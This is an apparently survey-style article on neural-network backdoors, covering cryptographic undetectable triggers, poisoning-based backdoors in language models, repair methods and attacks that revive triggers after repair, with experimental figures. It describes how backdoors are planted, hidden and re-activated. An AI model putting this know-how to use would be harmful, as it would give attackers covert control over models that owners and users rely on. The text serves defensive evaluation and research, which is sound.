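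A signature also has to reach the model almost exactly as the attacker wrote it. That is easy with a loan application or an uploaded file, but photographing a sticker on a stop sign would probably change too many of the input values. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor withstand changes much smaller than the trigger. Even then, the backdoor suits digital inputs better than physical ones.

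An exclusive backdoor does not give the original attacker exclusive control of the model, because an outsider can still use h's ordinary adversarial examples if h has any. The proof rules out anyone else changing the model's answers through small input changes only when the original training method produces a model without adversarial examples.

### Hidden from inspectors, but easy to copy

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that someone with all the weights cannot detect. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random weights and trains only the layer after it. The attacker uses the agreed data and training procedure, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient inspector can tell these numbers from truly random ones, under standard assumptions about lattice problems that newer encryption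 standards also rely on.

This backdoor is easy to copy, though, because the attacker activates it by adding the same key to every input. Suppose an outsider learns that the attacker changed (3, 1, 4) to (3.5, 1, 3.8). The outsider can subtract the first from the second to get the key, (0.5, 0, −0.2), and add it to any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor "highly replicable".

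An outsider might not even need an example. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the person who planted this backdoor, so a backdoor can be impossible to detect and still give its planter no advantage over anyone else.

The proof also applies to few real models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes the pre-trained models that people usually download. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the backdoor, but only for the same kind of model.

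Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of neural networks and to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but reveals little about how it does so. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique remains far from practical, and that in the 2024 work even the honest models have to contain scrambled programs.

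Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor comes closer to combining the two properties, but unlike an ordinary trigger, it makes the model's first layer produce almost the same result for two different inputs. For example, suppose that layer computes 0.9x₁ − 1.4x₂ + 0.51x₃. Adding 1 to all three values changes the result by only 0.01, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same number. With three values, anyone could find this by trying a few patterns. With thousands of values and many such sums, finding a pattern that barely changes any of the sums is as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The attacker avoids the search by choosing the pattern first and then drawing random weights to fit it.

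They measure the attacker's advantage as

strength = smallest output gap an efficient outsider can achieve / largest output gap with the key

A value above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage nobody else has. When the first layer compresses n inputs into m numbers, the strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), divided by smaller factors. The result requires whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

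The backdoored and honest models are also statistically close, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess which is which. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the statistical difference is on the order of √(m/n), where n/m is the first layer's compression ratio. Even with hundredfold compression, the difference is still on the order of 0.1.

This proves exclusivity against an outsider who has only the model. But the key is again a fixed pattern added to the input, so a single example reveals it. Whether a backdoor can have both properties therefore remains an open question. The proof also covers only pairs of inputs that the model confuses, not triggers that send images to a chosen target class.

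### Cryptography inside a language model

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) used cryptography to build backdoors in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They call these backdoors unelicitable, meaning that someone with all the weights still cannot make the model show the hidden behaviour without the trigger. Their method compiles cryptographic operations directly into the weights, as Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. An inspector can see every weight but may have no efficient way to recover the rule they encode.

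If the construction holds up, the searches that found triggers in language models would fail on such a model. Those searches succeeded on models that had learned their backdoors from examples, and a trigger can leak from a model only if the model has memorised it. But the attacker has to write part of the model by hand, as in the signature construction. Kaneko addresses whether poisoning data could give the same protection.

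### What data poisoning can and cannot hide

Kaneko assumes that the hidden rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. To acquire the backdoor, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. An inspector with an equally large set of labelled examples can therefore run the same training and produce a copy that learns the rule equally well. If the attacker's model misses at most 5% of triggers and responds to at most 3% of other inputs, the inspector's copy will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs overall.

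Training can plant the attacker's rule only if an efficient learner can learn it, and in that case the inspector can learn it too. Making the rule depend on a secret key doesn't help, because the key, like the rule itself, affects the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the inspector's models reached 85% to 93%. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, much as some cryptographic functions do. Both sides then scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without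 learning a rule that worked on new ones.

Three published text backdoors, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, behaved like the easy rule. In that order, the attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the inspector's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

These results help an inspector who has examples of the trigger, but an outsider normally has none. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights is not enough to provide these examples. In one experiment, the inspector had to obtain them from the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input, and the inspector used a trigger inversion method to generate inputs likely to contain them. The inspector already knew the target sentence and checked whether each input made the model produce it.

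With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correctly labelled examples. With three to eight, the inspector needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within the 10,000-example limit. Ordinary poisoning can therefore make a trigger harder to learn from the model alone, even though it offers no cryptographic protection.

Kaneko's theorem also doesn't show that outsiders can use every poisoned model, because it is about recognising triggers, and an outsider has to produce one. Someone who can recognise a trigger phrase or writing style can usually produce it easily. If the trigger is a signature, however, anyone with the verification key can recognise a valid one perfectly, but an outsider can't feasibly produce one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a poisoned model whose triggers are easy to recognise but hard to produce.

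Kaneko's experiments don't test this possibility, because half of all number lists were triggers under each rule, so anyone could find one by guessing. The failure to learn the hard rule suggests that ordinary training would also struggle to learn a signature check, though the two rules differ. An attacker who can only poison data has no known way to plant a backdoor with the guarantee that Goldwasser and colleagues proved, but nobody has proved this impossible.

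## Does removing the known trigger make the model safe again?

The owner of a backdoored model may prefer to repair it rather than train a new one. A post-training defence does this by changing the model's weights, usually with a small set of clean images and without the original training data. If several triggers activate the backdoor, a repair that stops only the original one may leave the model open to attack by anyone who finds another.

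### How repairs work

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images to try to remove the model's response to the trigger. Clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to change that response. Researchers have therefore tried to disrupt the backdoor more directly. Before computing each update, FT-SAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the error most, which favours solutions where small weight changes have little effect on the error. FST resets the final layer and retrains the model. Pruning methods such as ANP switch off neurons that seem to contribute to the backdoor.

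Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses a second network, which does not respond to the trigger, as a teacher. It trains the suspect model to focus on the same parts of each image as the teacher.

To unlearn a backdoor, the defender can recover a trigger with a search such as Neural Cleanse, stamp it on clean images, and retrain the model to label those images correctly. Methods such as i-BAU and SAU train on adversarial examples instead, on the assumption that many of these exploit the backdoor.

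Researchers usually judge a repair by the model's clean accuracy and the original trigger's attack success rate (ASR). They planted the backdoor themselves, so they already have the trigger, and its ASR takes minutes to measure and is easy to compare between papers. Testing for other triggers requires a search, and the result depends on how hard the researchers try. But the original trigger's ASR measures only whether that one pattern still works. It is a sufficient test if nobody will use another pattern, an assumption that Sun, Agarwal and Kolter challenged.

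### How much of the backdoor is left inside?

Zhu and colleagues, whose attack on repaired models was discussed earlier, asked whether the backdoor was gone or only dormant. They devised a backdoor existence coefficient, computed in three steps, that compares the backdoored model A, the repaired model D, and a clean model C.

1. In each layer of A, find the neurons whose activity changes most when the trigger appears.
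2. Run images with the trigger through all three models and record the activity of the neurons in those positions. Measure how similar D's activity is to A's, and how similar C's is to A's. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, gives 1 for a perfect match.
3. Rescale the result so that the clean model gets 0 and the backdoored model gets 1, and average over the N layers:

ρ = (1/N) · Σₗ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

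S_DA is the similarity between D and A in layer l, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose that in one layer the clean model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.2 and the repaired model's is 0.8. That layer contributes (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75, so by this measure three-quarters of the backdoor is still there.

The coefficient stayed well above zero in repaired models whose original trigger had almost stopped working. It was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU. It was high after FST, even though FST had cut the original trigger's average ASR to 2.40%. FST resets the final layer, which seems to disconnect the backdoor from the output while leaving the earlier layers mostly unchanged.

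The baseline has a problem, however, because the repaired model started from the backdoored model's weights, whereas the clean model was trained separately. Models with shared weights tend to respond alike for reasons unrelated to the trigger, which would raise the coefficient. Measuring the same similarity on neurons unrelated to the backdoor would show how much of it comes from this shared history. Zhu and colleagues do report that models with higher coefficients were usually easier to attack, so the coefficient probably reflects a real vulnerability. A defender can't compute it in practice, because it requires the original trigger and a clean model.

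### Reviving the original trigger

With access to the weights, Zhu and colleagues' re-activation attack uses PGD to find the fixed change Δ to the original trigger ξ that minimises

Σ [ CE( f(x with ξ + Δ), t ) − λ · log(1 − p) ], with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ

In this formula, CE is again the model's error on the target class t, p is the probability of the strongest competing class, and ρ is the perturbation budget, still 0.05 per pixel value. The second term penalises a confident answer for any class other than the target.

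An attacker without the weights can change random squares of the pattern, keeping each change that improves the scores returned by the model. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives their average attack success rates, in per cent, for seven backdoors in a CIFAR-10 classifier. The last row shows the same attack on a clean model.

| Repair | Original trigger | Changed trigger, with weights | Changed trigger, with scores only |
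|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.26 | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| i-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Clean model | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

After FT-SAM, the original trigger worked on 4.35% of images. A slightly changed version worked on 95.97% when the attacker had access to the weights and on 75.10% when the attacker used score queries. Someone who tested only the original trigger would think the model was safe.

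Comparison with a clean model weakens this result. When the attacker had the weights, the attack did 11 percentage points better on the FT-SAM models than on a clean model, but no better on the i-BAU models. When the attacker had only the scores, the models repaired by NAD, SAU and FST were harder to attack than the clean one. So after repair, the backdoor still helped the attack a fair amount on the FT-SAM models, but its effect was hard to see on some of the others, at least on CIFAR-10, where even clean models are easy to fool.

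Some unusual cases don't show up in the averages. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors exactly as strong as before, presumably because it found no suspicious class and changed nothing. On two of the NAD models, the search with score queries made the trigger less effective. For example, a blended pattern still worked 47.64% of the time after the repair, but only 14.14% after the search changed it.

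Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot search on the repaired model. This attacker repairs their own copies of the backdoored model with three methods, finds a change to the trigger that works on all three copies, and tries it on a model repaired by a different method. Changes developed on FT-SAM, SAU and FST models had an average ASR of 99.16% on Neural Cleanse models, 99.51% on NAD models and 85.18% on i-BAU models. Changes developed on Neural Cleanse, NAD and i-BAU models averaged 80.55% on SAU models and 70.33% on FST models. The published FT-SAM column exactly repeats the i-BAU results from the attack with weights, so it is probably a copying error. Results varied a lot between backdoors, and one change worked only 15.56% of the time on an SAU model. This test has no clean-model comparison.

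The same approach worked on the image-and-text model CLIP. The researchers poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image and text pairs so that the trigger made the model choose "banana". Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the original trigger's average ASR from 92.57% to 56.84%, and changing the trigger brought it back to 92.08%. CleanCLIP, a defence designed for these models, lowered the original trigger's ASR to 26.84%, but a changed trigger reached 80.46%. Triggers developed on the model with the other repair still reached 91.71% on the fine-tuned model and 70.19% on the CleanCLIP model.

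These results concern the original attacker more than an outsider. The search starts from the original trigger, and the attacker has at least 1,000 images that contain it, while an outsider has neither. An outsider who had recovered a rough copy of the trigger could try to improve it in the same way, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. They show that an owner who repairs a model can't assume that the person who planted the backdoor has lost access to it.

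### Alternative triggers after a repair

Abad and colleagues looked for trigger patterns unlike the original. They repaired CIFAR-10 models with NAD and with BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons in the way most likely to expose a backdoor. They then ran their feature-guided attack, which pushes an image's features along the backdoor direction. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

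| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Chance is about 10% here, so both repairs had nearly disabled most of the original triggers. The alternative triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time after BAN and 63% to 85% after NAD, even though NAD's teacher was a clean model trained on the full unpoisoned dataset. A defender with such a teacher could use it in place of the suspect model.

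The feature-guided attack needs the original trigger, so the attacker is again someone who knows it. Abad and colleagues also didn't test a clean model that had been through the same repair, and one of their results suggests that this matters. They don't give the perturbation budget for these tests, but their stated default is 8/255. At that budget, plain PGD reached the target class on only 22.34% of images in the unrepaired Input-Aware model. If the budget was the same here, the success rates of 74% and 85% after repair can hardly be left over from the backdoor, and the repair may have made the model easier to fool in general.

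They next gave the defender the original trigger. They fine-tuned the backdoored models for five passes through a dataset in which 10% of the images carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. The original trigger's attack success rate then fell close to chance for every backdoor except Input-Aware. Alternative triggers found before the fine-tuning often still worked, and new searches afterward also found working triggers.

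Abad and colleagues then tried unlearning the alternative triggers themselves, which had almost no effect. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models, the alternative triggers used for unlearning still worked 97.70% of the time for BadNets, 99.28% for WaNet and 95.73% for Blend. New alternative triggers worked about as often. For Input-Aware, the rate after unlearning was only 17.76%, which they describe as a partial exception. But plain PGD had seldom succeeded on that model even before unlearning, so unlearning may not be why the rate was low. On the VGG-19 model backdoored with Input-Aware, the rate was still 75.80%.

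Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor region survives when a defender blocks one path into it. That is possible, but ordinary adversarial examples would behave in much the same way. When each image is changed differently, the model has no common pattern to unlearn, and training on one fixed batch of adversarial examples generally doesn't stop an attacker from computing new ones. Abad and colleagues would have to repeat the procedure on a clean model to tell the two explanations apart.

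### Superficial safety

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) included that kind of control in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, but they were testing how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor. In their retuning attack, they trained the repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which (fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning) carried the original trigger and the target label.

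All the tested repairs failed. The attack success rate rose by about 82 percentage points on average after ANP and about 85 after FST, while it stayed low for clean models given the same images. A clean model and a repaired one can therefore behave identically but differ in how close they are to having a backdoor.

The only repair that held was fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which Min and colleagues call exact purification. Averaged over the backdoors in each setting, the ASR after retuning was between 0.5% and 3.3%. Abad and colleagues found essentially the same repair inadequate, because they used a different test. They tested whether any small change could still make the model assign an image to the target class, which is often possible in clean CIFAR-10 models too. Min and colleagues tested whether the original trigger was still easy to restore, and compared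 the repaired model with a clean one. On the present evidence, thorough unlearning of the true trigger may well remove most of what the poisoning added, but leave the ordinary weaknesses of a clean model.

Defenders rarely have the true trigger, however, and recovered triggers were a poor substitute. Models repaired with BTI-DBF, a method based on trigger inversion, relearned the backdoor, as did models repaired with the other methods.

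To see why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model W₀ and the repaired model W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. With the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% before the backdoored model made up much more than half of the mixture, because these repairs had moved the weights just far enough to stop the trigger. With exact purification, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture.

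Retuning requires changing the model's weights, which someone who only submits inputs can't do. Min and colleagues therefore built a second attack that imitates retuning by changing each pixel value in the image by up to 16/255. It raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points, but it worked only on images that already contained the original trigger, so it would not help an outsider. Min and colleagues describe the attack as needing only queries, but developing the pixel changes requires a retuned copy of the repaired model, and making that copy requires the weights or a good substitute. Changes developed against one repair reached an average ASR of 32.1% on models repaired in other ways.

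The first version of this attack also fooled clean models. The fix was to add a term to the objective that penalises success on the exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. This is a sensible way to separate backdoor triggers from adversarial examples, and an attack that uses alternative triggers could adopt it.

The retuning test also has to stop before a clean model learns the backdoor. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. One published type of repair, which removes a single direction from each part of the adapter, cut the ASR from 60.4% to zero in seconds. After one epoch of retuning on five poisoned examples, the ASR was back above 90% for most of the repairs they compared. The clean base model was still at 0%, but after a second epoch it had reached 100% as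 well. Someone who measured only after the second epoch could not tell a badly repaired model from one that never had a backdoor.

### Repairs that did better

Min and colleagues used their finding about mixed weights to design a stronger repair, path-aware minimisation (PAM). It computes each update for a model that has been moved part of the way back towards the backdoored one:

min over W of: L( f(W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖₂ ; x), y )

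The images x include some with triggers recovered by BTI-DBF, y gives their correct labels, and ρ now sets how far back to move. Because the backdoor is more active at that point, training continues to weaken it even after the repaired model no longer responds to the triggers. After retuning, the average ASR in six settings was between 0.95% and 7.48%, slightly higher than with exact purification but far lower than with the other repairs. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

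PAM still depends on finding a reasonable trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that this makes it weak against backdoors that BTI-DBF can't reconstruct well. They concluded that, for a complete repair, the unlearning task should resemble the backdoor task as closely as possible while interfering as little as possible with normal classification. Their method searches for changes to clean images that meet this condition and trains the model to ignore them. They report that it kept the ASR low under re-activation attacks, whereas retuning raised the ASR above 80% in most cases for models repaired with BTI-DBF, ANP or SAU.

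The ranking of repairs depends on the attack. SAU fared badly under retuning, but *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that, on traffic signs, SAU resisted an attack on the inputs better than FT-SAM and the paper's own pruning method. The SAU models were still about as likely as the others to give a wrong answer, so the attack often caused a mistake without reaching the target class. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that pruned models that combine images and text relearned their backdoors from as few as 50 poisoned samples. The ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own repair, which removes certain directions from the weights.

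Fu and Gao also propose a repair that removes several directions at once and adds harmless ones in their place. The repaired adapter stayed at or near 0% after one epoch of retuning and reached about 43% after two. It was harder to poison than the clean base model. They attribute this to the added directions, and found that repairs that only remove directions can at best return a model to the clean base model's level.

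### Can unlearning one trigger disable an unknown one?

Work from 2026 on language models is more encouraging for defenders. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", which made a model continue in French. Other triggers switched the text to German or capital letters, changed its mood, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

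They then trained each model to ignore one of its triggers and tested all the others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed between uppercase and lowercase. The same amount of training on ordinary text had no such effect, so further training alone did not cause the suppression. The result also held for two backdoors that had been in the Gaperon models since their initial training.

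The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception. They kept working almost every time when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the model changed during a removal, and compared the resulting profiles:

distance = Σ over parts of | change in removal 1 − change in removal 2 |

Removing one backdoor also suppressed a second when the removal's profile, meaning how much it changed each part of the model, was close to the profile of removing the second backdoor directly. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences for each part. For example, if one removal changes three parts by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and another changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. The suppression set in quite suddenly once the distance was small enough.

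All of the triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. A real attacker's trigger could look quite different. The unknown triggers in the study also belonged to other backdoors, and Bouger and colleagues didn't look for alternatives to the trigger they removed. If unlearning spreads from one backdoor to another, we might expect it to spread between triggers for the same backdoor too, but that remains untested.

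A defender who knows none of the attacker's triggers can still use this effect by planting a backdoor and then removing it. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and reports that the planted and unknown backdoors move together in the model's internal representations, so further training on normal answers removes both. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and clean performance stayed within 0.5% of the original.

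Li and colleagues, who had found gibberish triggers in backdoored chat models, used those strings to choose which neurons to suppress. They changed only about 0.1% of the neurons, but the average attack success rate of the planted triggers fell from 65.18% to 2.52%, even though the repair never used those triggers. This drop is some evidence that the gibberish strings and the planted triggers rely on the same neurons, which their attack success rates alone could not show. In the Trojan Square image model, by contrast, the original trigger survived pruning based on a recovered one.

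But these backdoors make the model answer harmful requests, so anything that makes it refuse more often will lower the ASR. Ordinary safety fine-tuning, which doesn't involve searching for a trigger, reduced the ASR to 1.22% on Qwen 2.5 and 2.05% on Gemma 2, but left it at 54.06% on Llama 2. Li and colleagues' main results don't include a new search for triggers in the pruned models, so other strings might still work.

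### What a fair test would include

Researchers should test a repair against two attackers. The original attacker has the trigger, some poisoned images and perhaps the weights, and will adjust the trigger until it works again. The outsider has the weights and clean images but no trigger. Most of the image experiments above used the original attacker, so they provide little evidence of how hard it is for an outsider to attack a repaired model. For both attackers, researchers need to run a new search on the repaired model, because an old trigger can fail just because the weights have changed. They should also assume the attacker knows which repair the defender used, and state the perturbation budget.

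Besides the usual clean model, the test needs a second one that has been through the same repair.

Suppose the same search succeeds on 30% of images with the clean model, 45% with the repaired clean model, 90% with the backdoored model and 50% with the repaired backdoored model. The right comparison is between the two repaired models, and the backdoor accounts for only the 5-percentage-point difference between them. Reporting the 50% alone would make the repair look like a failure. Comparing it with the original clean model's 30% would overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because 15 of the 20 points of difference come from the repair itself, which made the model easier to fool.

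Researchers testing retuning should use the same control. They would train the repaired model and a matched clean model on the same few poisoned examples and measure each model's ASR after every epoch. They should report results for each backdoor as well as the average, since an attacker needs only one backdoor to survive.

Finally, the repaired model has to remain useful. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that overall accuracy is too coarse to measure this, because a repair can harm some classes much more than others. In a test with ten equally common classes, a repair that only made the model miss an extra 20% of airplanes would lower overall accuracy by just 2 points. The target class may be especially at risk, because unlearning teaches the model to stop giving that answer.

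## Should a backdoored model be treated as compromised?

The owner of a backdoored model has to decide whether to keep using it, usually without being able to test conclusively whether a repair has worked.

1. A backdoor gives at least one person control over some of the model's answers.
2. Outsiders with access to the model can often gain similar control.
3. It is hard to verify that a repair has removed the backdoor.
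4. The owner therefore shouldn't trust the model just because its trigger is secret or because someone has blocked it.

### How much control does a backdoor give?

A backdoor gives someone control almost by definition, but only over the planted behaviour. A backdoor that makes the model label pandas as airplanes is little use to an attacker who wants the answer "truck". The attacker also has to get the trigger into the input, which is easy on a public website but hard if the images come straight from a hospital scanner.

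A low attack success rate (ASR) protects the owner less than it seems to. In the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese and colleagues point out that a weak backdoor may be enough if the attacker can try many times. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A trigger that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts. Cutting the attack success rate from 95% to 5% might therefore be enough for a system where an attacker gets one try, but not for a spam filter that accepts thousands of messages a day.

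### Can outsiders gain similar control?

An outsider can usually take control of a backdoored image classifier if its weights are published and its trigger is a patch. In the revised version of their study, Sun and colleagues attacked 80 backdoored TrojAI classifiers, 20 from each of four sets of increasing complexity, leaving out models triggered by photographic filters. Their new triggers had an average attack success rate of 98.76% on the simplest set and 82.20% on the most complex. In their user study, clean models resisted the same kind of hand-made patch, so the backdoor probably explains most of this success.

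Outsiders with the weights can also recover many short, fixed triggers from language models. There is less evidence for other kinds of trigger, and a backdoor that checks a digital signature is an exception.

Even if outsiders could never gain control of a backdoored model, the original attacker would still have the trigger, and a repair would still be hard to verify. The owner would have fewer people to worry about, but no reason to trust the model wherever the original attacker could reach it.

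The claim about outsiders matters most when the person who knows the trigger is trustworthy. For example, a company might plant a backdoor in its own model as a fingerprint to identify stolen copies, or as a trapdoor like those of Shan and colleagues. The risk then depends on whether anyone else can find a working trigger and what the planted behaviour would let them do.

### Can an owner verify a repair?

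An owner can check that the original trigger no longer works, but changed versions of it often still work. Scanning the repaired model may not reliably show whether a backdoor remains either. In a contest on language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. When Reese and colleagues tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, performance varied a lot, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing.

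Those backdoors were weak from the start, and nobody had repaired them. But a partial repair also leaves a weak backdoor, which a detector could miss for the same reason. The result may not apply to every kind of model, since detectors for question-answering models lost little accuracy in a similar test.

One objection is that nobody can prove an ordinary model safe either, since clean models learn shortcuts that act as natural backdoors. If lack of proof were enough to reject a model, the owner would have to reject every model.

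A known backdoor is still a reason to trust a model less, because an attacker has already influenced its training and may have planted more than one trigger. The owner should therefore compare the repaired model with whatever would replace it, instead of holding it to a standard that no model can meet.

### Who could exploit the model?

The answer depends on what the attacker can see and whether they already have a trigger.

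| Access | What the original attacker needs | What an outsider needs | Evidence that outsiders succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights: anyone who downloads the model | The trigger, or a changed version of it after a repair | Clean images for most classifiers; for some language models, only the model files | Strong for patches and short fixed phrases, weaker for other triggers |
| Score queries: users of a service that returns probabilities | The trigger; after a repair, up to 10,000 queries per image in tests by Zhu and colleagues | Many queries and, in most methods, a search for the target | Limited, because the most direct tests started from the original trigger |
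| Answers only: any user | The trigger; after a repair, a version developed on the attacker's own repaired copies | A very large number of queries, or a downloadable copy of the model | Weak, because the best query counts assume a known list of possible triggers |

If nobody has repaired the model, the original attacker needs only a way to submit an input. Hiding the weights or scores therefore mainly hinders outsiders.

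The BAIT scanner uses score queries to search a language model for a planted output. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the output and follows the most likely continuations, looking for a sequence to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT's developers tested it on 125 models, including three OpenAI models they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Its AUC averaged 0.98 across the tests. But an outsider who had recovered the planted output would still have to find a trigger that produces it.

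A hosted model may also be easier to attack than the last two rows suggest. Many services build on models that anyone can download, and NIST notes that a backdoor in such a model can survive later fine-tuning and safety training. An outsider could then search the public copy for a trigger and try it on the service. NIST also describes universal attack strings that transfer from open models to closed ones, though these target ordinary chat models and don't rely on a backdoor.

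### Any working trigger can raise the alarm

Alternative triggers also help defenders, who can find a backdoor without recovering the exact pattern that the attacker planted. The participants in the larger user study by Sun and colleagues had no experience of backdoors. Those who built patches from the smoothed model's adversarial examples still judged 89% of the models correctly without knowing the original triggers, compared with 68% for those who used ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for those who used saliency maps.

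Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that reconstructing part of a trigger is often enough to reveal a compromised language model too, because inexact versions of the trigger can also activate the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues go further and say that a defender needs only an input change that activates the backdoor region. But the defender still needs the clean-model comparison to tell such a change from an ordinary adversarial example.

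Even then, the trigger may come from a natural shortcut. NIST cites work showing that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack. This makes it hard to accuse a supplier of sabotage, but it may not change what the owner should do. If a small sticker makes a traffic-sign detector misread almost every stop sign, the detector is unsafe whether or not anyone intended the flaw.

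A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may have a kind of trigger that the search doesn't cover. A substitute trigger doesn't show the owner what to look for in records of past inputs, and it may not be close enough to the original for reliable unlearning.

### What can the owner do?

Discarding the model and training a new one on trusted data is the only option that removes the backdoor without anyone finding it. The owner must pay for a full training run, which may be reasonable for a small classifier but too expensive for someone who downloaded a large language model because they couldn't afford to train one.

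Trusted data can be scarce too. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and models it relies on. NIST describes how an attacker might buy lapsed web domains that a published dataset links to and replace their contents. Checking the downloads against the publisher's hashes (digital fingerprints) would catch that substitution, but not poison already present when the publisher computed the hashes. If the attacker tampered with the training code, the owner has to replace that as well. A new model will still have ordinary adversarial examples.

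Returning to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, costs much less. But the owner has to know when the backdoor was added, and loses whatever the model learned after that checkpoint. A checkpoint from before fine-tuning doesn't help if the downloaded base model already had the backdoor.

Running a recovered trigger on each checkpoint could show roughly when the backdoor appeared. But a trigger fitted to the final weights may fail on earlier checkpoints that already have the backdoor, so the owner should repeat the search on the chosen checkpoint. If poisoned data caused the problem, the owner also has to remove that data before training resumes. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces an attack on the deployed model back to the malicious training examples.

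Repairing the model and then searching it for new triggers keeps most of its training. It takes clean data, which Reese and colleagues note is cheap for everyday photographs but can be expensive in fields such as medical imaging. It may also make the model less accurate. The TrojAI programme combined the two effects of a repair in a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

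If a repair cuts the ASR from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 85%, its fidelity is 0.947 × 0.944 = 0.89. For clean models the first factor is set to 1, so the score measures only the fraction of accuracy the model keeps after the repair.

Repair methods performed very differently on the programme's image classifiers. A simple pruning method had a fidelity of 0.52 and left clean models only 51% accurate, so an owner who used it as a precaution could ruin a good model. A method that corrects the classifier's internal activity had a fidelity of 0.97 and left an ASR of 7%, but its developers trained it on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, which few owners would have. Fidelity also reflects only the triggers that the tester tries.

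Another form of repair is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the suspect one. In an article from AFCEA, a US association for defence communications, TrojAI's programme manager calls it "pretty reliable" for removing some triggers, but the owner may not know which triggers remain. A repair can also make the remaining backdoor harder to find, as adversarial training did with language models in earlier work that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite.

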